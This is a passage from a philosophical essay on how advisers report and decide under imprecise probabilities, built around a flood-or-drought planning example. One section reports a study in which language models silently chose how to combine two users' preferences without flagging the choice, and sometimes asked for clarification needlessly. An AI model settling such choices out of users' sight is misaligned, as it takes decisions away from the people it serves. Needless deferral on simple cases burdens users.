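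Rudner had already answered this proposal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must have judged the evidence strong enough for that. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his account looks little like ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his own proposal but could not save the idea that scientists should accept hypotheses.

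Rudner's answer applies most strongly when an adviser reports a single number. An adviser who reports a 0.55 probability of floods has accepted equal weights for the two models, and the council's choice depends on those weights. Reporting both figures, 0.3 and 0.8, avoids the weighting, but the adviser has still decided to include these two models and leave out, say, a third team's figure of 0.05. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate their results. This seems right, but advisers can still make fewer value judgments and show the council the ones they make.

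### Four forms of report

An adviser who wants to leave the choice open has several ways to describe the evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Form of report | In the flood-or-drought example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Range of probabilities | Floods have a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 | Which team gave which figure, and how many agree |
| Results prior by prior | Drought defence is best at 0.3, flood defence at 0.8 | How far to trust each model |
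| Surviving options | Flood defence and drought defence, and perhaps the mixed scheme | How much the region loses if it picks the wrong one |
| Probability with a confidence grade | Floods are more likely than drought (low confidence) | What the adviser could say with more confidence |

Ranges can mislead when an adviser gives one for each option. Flood defence has an expected value between 30 and 80. If an engineer improves it by one point in both kinds of weather, the range becomes 31 to 81. The improved version is better under every prior, but the two ranges overlap so much that the choice looks unclear. The council needs to know how the options compare under the same prior, which separate ranges don't show.

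Reporting the results for each prior avoids the problem but takes a lot of space. A small table can hold results for two models, but not for the 972 hurricane models in the Florida assessment. *A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties* lists presenting such trade-offs clearly as one of the unsolved challenges for people who study climate risk. A list of surviving options is much shorter, but the adviser has to choose a rule for making it. Maximality would keep the mixed scheme on the list and E-admissibility would remove it, so a council that saw only the E-admissibility list might not know that the adviser had already ruled out the cautious option.

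### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes the best-known reports in which authors grade their own probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales they use.

The *likelihood* scale assigns words to ranges of probability. "About as likely as not" means 33–66%, "likely" 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%. Matching terms cover unlikely outcomes. The *confidence* scale has five grades, from very low to very high. Authors choose a grade by judging how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. A confidence grade is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean, for example, an 80% chance of being right.

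The Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013, used both scales for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

| Claim about climate sensitivity | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C | At least 66% | High |
| Extremely unlikely below 1°C | At most 5% | High |
| Very unlikely above 6°C | At most 10% | Medium |

The authors were therefore less sure of their limit on extreme warming than of their other two claims. A single probability distribution would have hidden that difference. An IPCC finding that gives a probability without a confidence grade implies high or very high confidence.

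No term on the likelihood scale covers the flood-or-drought example's range of 0.3 to 0.8. "About as likely as not" comes closest, but Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge. If a quantity is poorly understood and could go in either direction, they ask authors to withhold the confidence grade, state how much evidence there is and how far it agrees, and describe the evidence for each direction. For the planner, that means reporting both models.

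They also ask for a *traceable account*, a description of how the authors got from the evidence to the finding. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The disagreement may then disappear before anyone can report it.

*Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC reports published after the Fifth Assessment, notes complaints that authors used the scales inconsistently in that assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

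### How a decision-maker can use a confidence grade

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes a rule that could use a grade like this. Experts grade their claims, and policymakers decide how much confidence a decision needs.

A single range can reflect both the evidence and the caution of the person using it. Hill imagines Ann and Bob betting on an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Both follow the worst-case rule, but Ann acts as if the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, while Bob uses 0.25 to 0.75. Bob may know more about the urn, or he may just be less cautious, and their ranges don't show which. Similarly, a council that receives the range 0.3 to 0.8 can't tell whether the evidence is that poor or the adviser widened the range to be safe. If the adviser reports 0.52 to 0.65 with low confidence and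 0.3 to 0.8 with high confidence, the council can decide for itself how cautious to be.

In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) apply this to climate sensitivity. They construct a set of probability distributions that fits the IPCC's findings, in which the probability that sensitivity exceeds 6°C is at most 10% with medium confidence and at most 20% with high confidence. Suppose a city would build a higher sea wall only if that probability might exceed 15%. It would build the wall if it wanted high confidence, but not if medium confidence were enough.

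The IPCC published only the medium-confidence figure, so a city that wanted high confidence would have no figure to use. Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC answered the same question at two levels of confidence. They recommend that it do so where the evidence allows, because authors who pick one level partly decide how cautious their readers should be. They also suggest asking policymakers at the start which levels they need. This advice could still affect the next assessment, since the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of its physical-science draft for August to October 2026, with more review stages to follow.

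This only works if different experts mean the same thing by "high confidence". Hill proposes a scale based on an urn of 20 red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball several times, replacing it each time, and half the draws are red. The experts consider the claim that the probability of red is at least 0.4, which means that at least 8 of the balls are red. Ten draws give this claim some support and 100 draws give it much more. One possible measure of the support is the probability that the claim is true. If every mix of colours is equally probable at the start, this is about 81% after ten draws and 99.6% after 100. An expert can then say that they are as confident in a climate claim as they would be in the urn claim after, say, 40 draws. The scale gives experts a common reference point, though comparing a climate model with a number of draws still takes a good deal of judgement.

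*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that climate scientists cannot carry out the proposal. To sort probability distributions by confidence, they would need a full set of them, each based on all the evidence. For most climate variables, nobody has produced even one. Even for climate sensitivity, which is among the best-studied variables, one of the first attempts to combine all the main kinds of evidence came only in 2020. The paper adds that even if scientists had the distributions, they would have no principled way to rank them.

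Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that they never committed to a particular procedure, and that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment used a version of this one. The critique does show that authors can't yet produce these grades mechanically for most variables. But an author team could give a narrow range it thinks is probably right and a wider one it would defend more firmly, without first listing every distribution.

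### A sample report

The planner's report to the council could be quite short:

> One climate model puts the probability of floods at 0.3 and the other at 0.8, and we know of no good reason to trust one more than the other. If the first model is right, drought defence is best, with an expected value of 70, against 38 for the mixed scheme and 30 for flood defence. If the second is right, flood defence is best, with 80, against 38 for the mixed scheme and 20 for drought defence. A council that averages the models should build flood defence if it gives the first model less than 60% of the weight, and drought defence if it gives it more. The mixed scheme is not best at any weight, but it has the highest expected value in the worst case. With new evidence about the weather, both models would favour the same defence if the evidence favoured floods by more than about 2.3 to 1, or drought by more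 than 4 to 1. Testing the models on past years could also help. If both had given these same probabilities for one earlier year, a drought that year would raise the first model's weight from 50% to 78%, and a flood would raise the second model's weight from 50% to 73%.

The 60% figure is probably the most useful part. Council members who could never agree on an exact weight might easily agree on whether it is above or below 60%. If they can't, they at least know what they disagree about. They can also use the last paragraph to judge whether a proposed study is worth paying for, because a study that could only produce evidence of 1.5 to 1 would leave the models in conflict.

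The planner has still made some choices. The report covers two models and three projects, and it mentions averaging and the worst case but not regret. The council can question these choices because it can see them.

### Language models that lay out the alternatives

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether language models can give this kind of report. The disagreement was between people instead of priors. Two users rated five options, and a model had to recommend one for both.

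Du compared two rules for combining the ratings. One picks the option with the highest total, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, the users gave option C ratings of 1 and 9, and both gave option D a 4. C has the higher total (10 against 8), but D has the better lower rating (4 against 1). The first rule resembles equal-weight pooling, and the second resembles the worst-case rule. If each climate model's expected values for the projects were treated as one user's ratings, the first rule would pick flood defence, with a total of 110, and the second would pick the mixed scheme.

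The study used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. In 600 of each, the two rules picked different options. Each model saw every set under three kinds of instruction:

- The users asked for a recommendation and did not say who should decide how to combine their ratings.
- The users kept that decision, and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different options.
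- The users told the model to choose a reasonable approach itself.

With three models, this produced 18,000 responses. All rows of the table except the last give results for the sets in which the rules disagreed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked an option when nobody said who should decide | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Picked an option when the users kept the decision | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
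| Picked an option when the users handed over the decision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the highest total after a handover, invented ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Chose the highest total after a handover, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |
| Picked an option when the users kept the decision but had the same favourite | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |

When the users kept the decision, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option, then asked the users which approach they wanted. Du calls this *structured deferral*. It is more helpful than a refusal because the users learn exactly what they have to decide. The models mostly stopped asking when both users had the same favourite, so they were not just treating the instruction as a ban on recommendations.

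In other cases the models may have asked too often. When the users had different favourites but both rules picked the same option, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 65% for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking is defensible here because a third rule might pick another option, but users with a simple decision could find it tiresome.

The instruction told the models to consult the users, so the second row of the table mostly measures whether they follow instructions. The first row is more worrying because, without an instruction, the models nearly always settled the question themselves, and the users could easily have missed that there was one. The answer depended heavily on which model they asked, although all three applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. It also depended partly on chance, since the recommendation changed in 8%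 to 20% of cases, depending on the model, when Du repeated an identical request.

These were single exchanges with numerical ratings, which made the conflict easy to find. A planner's climate reports are longer and messier, and a model might not notice that two of them support different projects.

### Readers who misunderstand

Leaving the choice to the council is only useful if the council understands the report. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a number for each probability term. Their numbers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they had those definitions in front of them.

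Such mistakes could easily change a decision. If the planner reports that floods are "likely", a council member who takes this to mean 45% would vote for drought defence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the outcome seems, so they could assign "likely" a different probability for a wet spring than for a disastrous flood.

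The obvious remedy is to print the numbers, which Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer when authors have enough information. This seems to help. In the 2009 experiment, people gave answers closer to the official meanings when the sentences included the numerical range beside each term. Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend stating the probability of each outcome, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. The planner should therefore write "a 30% chance of floods and a 70% chance of drought". A council member could still read "0.3 to 0.8", take the middle, and act on 0.55 without noticing that this gives the models equal weight. The sample report makes this less likely by stating what follows from each model.

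Readers can also make mistakes when they combine findings. Bradley and colleagues point out that low rainfall and low temperatures can each be likely without both together being likely. If each has a probability of 66%, the probability of both could be as low as 32%. An adviser who knows the council cares about the combination should report on it directly.

People seem to take some account of how firm a probability is. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, subjects relied less on their first estimate when they had seen the grid only briefly. But their doubts came from their own experience, and a confidence grade in brackets may have less effect.

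### Vagueness and responsibility

An adviser who reports that the probability of floods is between 0 and 1 can't be wrong, but tells the council nothing useful. Wide ranges protect the adviser's reputation but give the council less help in deciding. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against findings so general that they lose their meaning, but advisers may still be tempted to give wide ranges. Cooke's method of scoring experts partly helps because it rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones. However, it needs questions with known answers, which an adviser on a single project may not have.

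The adviser can also say that the choice was political while the council says that it followed the science, which leaves the farmer whose crops failed with nobody to hold to account. A precise report makes it harder for them to avoid responsibility this way. If the council builds drought defence after reading the sample report, it must either give the first model more than 60% of the weight or have some reason other than the average, and residents can ask which. Even Rudner, who thought scientists could not avoid value judgments, held that objectivity partly meant being precise about which ones an inquiry contained.

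The most basic objection is that a report leaves the decision unmade. The adviser's job may end there, but the council still has to choose. It may have something the adviser lacks, such as local knowledge or the authority to decide whether the valley or the farmers should bear more of the risk. If it has neither, it faces the adviser's original problem and will have to average the models, guard against the worst case or use some other rule. An adviser who expects this could add a recommendation and name the rule behind it, as long as the council can still see which options it would choose under the other rules.

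## Whether keeping several priors leads to avoidable losses

A planner who keeps both climate models can follow a reasonable rule at every step and still do badly over a series of decisions. Critics of sets of priors have constructed cases in which someone turns down a sure profit, or pays not to receive free information. A person who sticks to a single prior and maximises expected value would never do either.

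### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. His argument rests on two bets, offered one right after the other. The example below adapts them to floods, with the probability of floods anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

| | Floods | Drought | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
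| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 7.5 | −5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −2.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bet A is worth taking when the probability of floods is below 0.6, and bet B when it is above 0.4. Anyone with a single prior will therefore take at least one of them. But each bet is better than nothing under one of the planner's two models and worse than nothing under the other, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the planner to refuse A and then refuse B, although taking both would have gained 5 points whether or not it flooded.

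In Elga's set-up, the planner knows from the start that both bets will be offered, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money, so neither bad luck nor surprise excuses refusing both. Elga thinks refusing both is obviously irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

Taking bet A amounts to selling, for 15, a contract that pays 25 if floods come, and taking bet B amounts to buying the same contract for 10. A planner who refuses both passes up the chance to buy at 10 and sell at 15. The gap between the two prices can be almost 25 times the width of the planner's range of probabilities. With a range from 0.3 to 0.8, the planner could pass up nearly 12.5 points, but with a range from 0.50 to 0.52 they could pass up no more than half a point.

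The permissive rules don't require the planner to refuse both bets. But a planner who tosses a coin to decide whether to take each one will average 2.5 points under every prior, half of what taking both guarantees.

A stricter rule could prevent the loss. For example, the planner could value every bet at the midpoint of the range, 0.55, which would make a contract paying 100 in floods worth exactly 55. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence cannot single out 0.55 as the probability of floods, it is hard to see how it could single out 55 as the right price. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adds that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss found a case in which someone who follows it bets like nobody with a single prior. (When there are three or more possible outcomes, the midpoints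 need not add up to 1.)

In the errata, Elga also withdraws part of the original argument, which had included the worst-case rule among those that permit refusing both bets. Taken separately, the bets have worst cases of −5 for A and −2.5 for B. But someone who follows this rule and already holds A will accept B, because adding it turns a worst case of −5 into a certain gain of 5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing. Someone who looks ahead will therefore see that accepting A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, and will take both bets.

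Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem under maximality. The planner may take or refuse B whether or not they hold A, so it is still permissible to refuse each one in turn.

### Planning ahead

One reply is that the planner should consider the two bets together. Taking both beats taking neither under every prior, so maximality forbids a plan to refuse both. But if the planner has already refused A when considering B, the sure gain is no longer available, and B alone is better than nothing under one model and worse under the other. Maximality then permits refusing B as well, unless the decision rule also takes the earlier refusal into account.

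One suggestion is that refusing A should change what the planner believes. The refusal makes sense only if the probability of floods is at least 0.6, so the range shrinks to 0.6–0.8. Bet B is then worth between 5 and 10, and the planner takes it. Elga objects that the planner has learned nothing about the weather. If you can't tell whether it will rain and you put on a poncho instead of a suede jacket, your choice gives you no reason to become more confident of rain. I see no good answer to this objection, and the suggestion makes beliefs depend on what is convenient.

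The planner could instead leave the range unchanged, refuse A with a plan to take B, and then keep to that plan. A similar proposal is that each refusal is rational but refusing both is not. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is considering B, and in the other she is offered only B. Her beliefs about the weather and the amounts she could still win or lose are the same in both. Elga concludes that if she may refuse B in one situation, she may refuse it in the other. He sees no reason for a rule against breaking plans if she doesn't mind breaking them.

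Some philosophers reply that people who keep to their plans get more of what they want, which is a reason to keep them that doesn't depend on guilt. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reject Elga's assumptions as too strong and argue that someone with a set of priors can make reasonable sequences of choices. The dispute matters less for a public body than for Sally, because the planner can give a broker written instructions before the first offer, and the broker will follow them whatever the planner thinks by the second. Bracketing needed similar advance planning to stop its circular rankings from costing money.

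Judging whole sequences, however, requires remembering earlier choices, as Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*. If a new official takes over between the two offers and doesn't know that the region refused A, they may refuse B as well. An official with a single prior of 0.55 would take B without needing to know what happened before.

The number of plans also grows quickly. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, describe a small problem with twelve complete plans. With precise probabilities, working backwards from the last choice settles the later choices and leaves four plans to compare. With ranges of probabilities and a very permissive rule, none of the later choices is settled, so all twelve remain. Listing every plan is impractical in a large problem.

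It is also hard to design a rule that handles sequences of choices well and keeps the caution that made sets of priors attractive. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Seamus Bradley (2019) finds that avoiding unknown odds is hard to justify under any of the recent rules by Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud when the choices are spread over time.

### Paying not to learn

The worst-case rule handles Elga's bets, but it can go wrong when the planner can learn something. Suppose the flood season is over and the planner doesn't know whether floods came. A colleague who does know tosses a fair coin out of the planner's sight. The colleague offers to say whether the coin "matches" the weather, meaning that it landed heads and floods came, or it landed tails and they did not.

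Before the answer, the probability of heads is 0.5 under both models. If p is a model's probability of floods, then after hearing that the coin matches, the probability of heads is

0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p.

The planner's probability of heads therefore spreads from 0.5 to the range 0.3 to 0.8. If the coin doesn't match, the same calculation gives 1 − p, and the range is 0.2 to 0.7. Statisticians call this spreading *dilation*, and here it happens whichever answer the planner hears.

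Now suppose the planner can stake 4 points on a bet that returns 10 if the coin landed heads.

| | Probability of heads | Expected gain from the bet | Choice under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.5 | 1 | Accept |
| Coin matches the weather | 0.3 to 0.8 | −1 to 4 | Refuse |
| Coin doesn't match | 0.2 to 0.7 | −2 to 3 | Refuse |

A planner who follows the worst-case rule accepts the bet now but will refuse it after hearing either answer. Hearing the answer reduces the planner's expected gain from 1 point to 0, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as 1 point to keep the colleague quiet.

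This can't happen with a single prior. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The information lets you choose the best option for each possible answer, and you can still choose the option you would have chosen without it. Someone who accepts the 0.8 model would take the bet only if the coin matched, and would expect to gain 0.5 × 4 = 2. Someone who accepts the 0.3 model would take it only if the coin didn't match, and would expect to gain 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Both expect more than the 1 point they would expect without learning.

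Learning is worthwhile under both models, but the planner would pay to avoid it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain this by treating the priors as members of a committee. Each member would want the answer if they alone made the decision afterwards. But the committee decides by the worst case, and one member will object to the bet whatever the answer is. Both members foresee this, so they prefer to bet now.

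If the committee could bind itself to accept the bet after either answer, learning the answer would do no harm, because the committee would still expect to gain 1 point under each model. The loss comes from its later choice, which it can foresee but not control, like someone who expects to give in to temptation.

Maximality does a little better here. The planner may accept or refuse the bet after either answer, so they don't know beforehand what they will do. Under the 0.8 model, learning could be worth anything from −1, if the planner bets only when the coin doesn't match, to 2, if they bet only when it does. Paying a small fee to avoid the answer is worth slightly less than 1. Since this lies between those values, neither learning nor paying is clearly better, and both are permissible. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits the planner to learn when information is free,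 because the possible results of learning always include the one that each committee member would choose if they were in charge.

They think no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better than this. They would therefore weaken the requirement, so that a rational person may avoid free information but is never required to. This is an advantage over the worst-case rule, but it guarantees less than a single prior does, because a planner who picks at random among permissible options will sometimes pay to avoid information.

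### Whether dilation is a mistake

Some philosophers think the spreading is a sign that something is wrong with sets of priors. In a similar example by Roger White, you know nothing about the claim matched with the coin, and either answer spreads your probability of heads to the full range from 0 to 1. White argues that the answer looks irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. And if you already know you will end up with the full range whatever you hear, it seems you should have that range now.

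The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good answer to the charge of irrelevance. If floods are likely, a match is evidence for heads, and if they are unlikely, it is evidence for tails. Only someone whose probability of floods is exactly 0.5 can ignore it. The planner doesn't know how likely floods are, and so doesn't know whether a match favors heads or tails. Two people who accepted different models would agree about the coin before learning of the match and disagree afterwards, without either having made a mistake.

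Each prior separately meets the requirement that present beliefs equal the average of expected future ones. Under the 0.3 model, the probability of heads will become 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances. Under the 0.8 model, it will become 0.8 or 0.2, also with equal chances. Both pairs average 0.5. The range is similar after either answer, but the answer determines which prior gives the higher probability. A planner who records only the ends of the range loses this information.

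These replies make dilation reasonable as a description of what the planner knows, but they don't make the worst-case chooser's payment reasonable. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider whether dilation could be prevented by a different way of updating or a limit on which sets of priors are reasonable. But in *Can free evidence be bad?* they argue that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the usual way of updating. If they are right, the unreasonable payment must be due to the worst-case rule.

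The same thing can happen outside the contrived coin example, when experts disagree about what ordinary evidence means. If one team regards a warm sea as a sign of floods and another regards it as a sign of drought, learning the sea temperature can move their forecasts further apart, whether it is high or low.

### Belief inertia

Evidence can also leave the range unchanged, as it does when the set includes every prior between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Evidence that is 1,000 times as probable when floods are coming as when they are not raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.999, but it raises a prior of one in a million only to about 0.001, and the full set contains even lower priors. In an example from Peden and colleagues, someone starts with this set for an unfamiliar coin and sees it land heads 100 times in a row, but their range for the probability of heads on the next toss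 is still 0 to 1.

Cutting off the extreme probabilities doesn't always help, because a prior can also assume with certainty that past events have no bearing on future ones. Suppose one climate model gives every year an independent 0.3 chance of floods, and the other gives 0.8. Floods then occur in eight of the next ten years. This record is about 209 times as probable under the 0.8 model, but neither model's forecast for the following year changes. If the planner only updates each model separately, the range of forecasts will always be 0.3 to 0.8.

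The planner can avoid this problem by putting weights on the models and letting the weights vary. If every prior in the set gives the 0.8 model between 10% and 90% of the weight, the range for next year's floods starts at 0.35 to 0.75 and moves to about 0.78 to 0.80 after the ten years. The planner learns this quickly only because the set excludes priors that put nearly all the weight on one model.

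Defenders of sets of priors generally accept an exclusion of this kind. Rinard argues that the full range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley thought it natural that someone who starts in complete ignorance should stay there, and noted that someone whose set comes close to the full range can still learn. But with the exclusion, the planner's starting set no longer represents complete ignorance, which was one of the main reasons for using a set. A planner who starts with a very wide set may also take a long time to learn anything useful.

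### The coin-betting simulations

In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) used simulations to measure how much bettors lose by learning slowly. The simulated players bet on a coin without knowing its bias. In each game, a player saw four tosses and then chose whether to bet on the fifth. The price was a random number between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.7, for example, a bet on heads won 0.3 or lost 0.7, and a bet on tails won 0.7 or lost 0.3. A player who didn't bet got 0.

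Each test consisted of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remembered all earlier tosses. The researchers used five coins, whose probabilities of landing heads were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every player faced the same tosses and prices.

One player had a single *flat prior*, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, that player's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which soon comes close to the observed share of heads. The other players used a set of priors ranging from strongly favouring heads to strongly favouring tails, and followed nine different decision rules.

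Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, report that using the flat prior earned significantly more than the nine rules on average across the games and coins. The flat prior consistently beat all nine on the most biased coins. On the other coins, some rules matched it but none did better.

The flat prior was also the best at avoiding an overall loss. This is more surprising, because people often defend sets of priors as the cautious choice. Abstaining never lost a player money, but players who abstained missed bets that players using the flat prior won, so they had smaller winnings to cover later losses.

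Peden and colleagues illustrate the reason with a game. A coin lands heads 90% of the time, the price of a bet is 0.7, and a player has seen eight heads in nine tosses. The set of priors ranges from one that treats the coin as if it had already landed heads 99 times and tails once to one that treats it as if it had landed heads once and tails 99 times. Their best-performing rule, which they call Optimist, is the Hurwicz rule with three-quarters of the weight on a bet's highest expected value. The table adds a player who follows the worst-case rule.

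| Player | Probability of heads | Choice | Expected payoff, given the coin's true bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.82 | Heads | 0.2 |
| Set of priors, Optimist rule | 0.08 to 0.98 | Tails | −0.2 |
| Set of priors, worst-case rule | 0.08 to 0.98 | Abstain | 0 |

Nine tosses have barely narrowed the set's range. Its width after n tosses is 98/(100 + n), which is still 0.49 after 100 tosses and falls to 0.1 only after 880 tosses, or 176 games. Someone using the flat prior would have been making good bets for most of that time.

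### Other ways of updating

The sets did badly even when the players updated them differently. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, repeated the game with Dempster's rule, the method behind Zadeh's two doctors, and kept the starting range and decision rules the same. The gap with the flat prior remained, even though Dempster's rule always gives a range at least as narrow as ordinary updating does.

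Peden and colleagues also tried a more drastic method called Alpha Cut, which discards the priors that predicted the evidence poorly compared with the best prior in the set. In their test, it discarded any prior that gave the evidence less than 75% of the probability the best prior gave it. With the Optimist rule, the results were no better than with ordinary updating. The method raises the lowest probability of heads when a player is considering heads, but it does the same for tails when the player is considering tails.

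Alpha Cut is slow, and this also exposes it to guaranteed losses. After three heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of at least 0.74 and tails a probability of at least 0.72. A player using it would therefore pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 on heads and another 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 on tails, and be certain to lose 0.2. Alpha Cut can also rule out a fair coin after a single toss. A modified version, which uses only the range for whichever side has come up more often, did well on very biased coins and badly on the rest.

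Another method, *calibration*, did match the flat prior. It is based on work by Henry Kyburg and takes its range from a statistical confidence interval around the observed share of heads. It can start from the full range of 0 to 1 and still learn quickly. In the game, it did best with 50% intervals, which are much narrower than the 95% intervals scientists normally use. With these intervals and the Optimist rule, its choices were almost the same as the flat prior's. So a player can start in complete ignorance and still bet well, but this player did so by quickly coming to act as if it had a single prior. Calibration also leaves a player open to sure losses over a series of bets unless they plan ahead.

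### Why the coin game suits a flat prior

Learning from experience is unusually easy in this game because the coin's bias never changes, every toss is relevant to the next, and players see the result whether or not they bet. A region has only one flood season a year, so 1,000 games correspond to 5,000 years of weather, and the climate would change over that time. Someone who quickly learned the old flood frequency could be confidently wrong about the new one.

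The five coins also suit this particular prior, because their probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, roughly as a flat prior would predict. Someone betting with the prior at the heads end of the set would have put the probability of heads at 0.92 after seeing one head in nine tosses, and would have lost a lot of money on the coins that mostly land tails. The simulations therefore compare a well-chosen single prior with a set that contains some very bad ones, but in the planner's problem nobody knows which single prior is well chosen.

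A narrower set would have done much better. If the most extreme priors had counted as two heads and one tail, or the reverse, the range after eight heads in nine tosses would have been 0.75 to 0.83. Betting on heads at a price of 0.7 would then have had a positive expected return under every prior in the set. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that narrower sets perform better, but argue that such sets represent the players' initial ignorance less well. They call this trade-off the *ambiguity dilemma* and do not think it is a reason to give up sets of priors altogether. They suggest that a single prior may be preferable for an AI system that has to make successful practical decisions, while a wide set might suit one intended to reason as people do.

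The payoffs make abstaining look worse than it often is. If the probability of heads is p and the price is δ, a bet on heads is worth p − δ and a bet on tails is worth δ − p. One of these bets is always at least as good as abstaining, so no single prior makes abstaining better than both bets. The same is true of the mixed scheme. In many real decisions, doing nothing can be better than every available project, and cautious rules might do better in a test that included such cases.

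The players also always have enough money for the next bet, so an early mistake costs them only what they staked. But if a region's defences fail in the first year, the damage could be too great to make up over the next 999 years.

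## Whether waiting or keeping the default is neutral

In the coin-betting simulations, a player who abstained got exactly 0, but a region that puts off choosing its defences still faces floods or drought with whatever it already has. This is a problem whether a planner keeps the default until the evidence is stronger, a planner waits for a reviewer, or a council argues for a year about an adviser's report. If the region has old drought defences, it will do well in a drought and badly in a flood, just as if the planner had chosen drought defences on purpose.

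### How the default changes the choice

No option in the flood-or-drought example beats another under both models, so under Bewley's rule the planner keeps whichever one the region already has. If the region has no defences, and having none is worth 0 in either kind of weather, all three options beat the default under both models. The planner should then build one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which.

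Ortoleva's *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (2008) adds a second step. In one version, a person leaves the status quo only for something better under every prior in a large set, then ranks the options that pass by their worst case in a smaller set. Suppose the large set runs from 0.3 to 0.8 and the smaller one from 0.4 to 0.7. A planner who starts with no defences builds flood defence, because its worst case in the smaller set is 40, against 38 for the mixed scheme and 30 for drought defence. A planner who starts with the mixed scheme keeps it, because flood defence is worth only 30 at a prior of 0.3, less than the mixed scheme's 38. In this model, having a status quo makes people more cautious.

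People seem to behave this way. Ortoleva cites an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave subjects a bet like Ellsberg's and then offered to exchange it for another. Subjects tended to keep the bet they had, even when its odds were unknown and the other bet's odds were known. The experimenters chose each subject's starting bet, so it had no special merit.

*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter rule, under which people leave the default only if the new option's worst case is better than the default's best case. Suppose the region has flood defence, and an engineer offers a free improvement worth one extra point in both floods and drought. The improved version is worth 31 at worst and the existing one 80 at best, so the planner refuses. The planner would accept only an improvement worth more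 than 50 points. Echenique and colleagues use the rule to explain why people in experiments sometimes reject an option that is better whatever happens, but it is hard to defend as advice.

### What could justify favouring the default

A planner might favour the default because they can leave it later but could not undo the change. This is a good reason when it is true, but sometimes the default does permanent damage. For example, a town without flood defences may lose buildings that nobody can replace.

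Consent is another reason to keep the default. If residents voted for the mixed scheme, the planner owes them a good justification for replacing it. Consent is a much weaker reason if the scheme is a century old and nobody has asked the people who now bear its risks.

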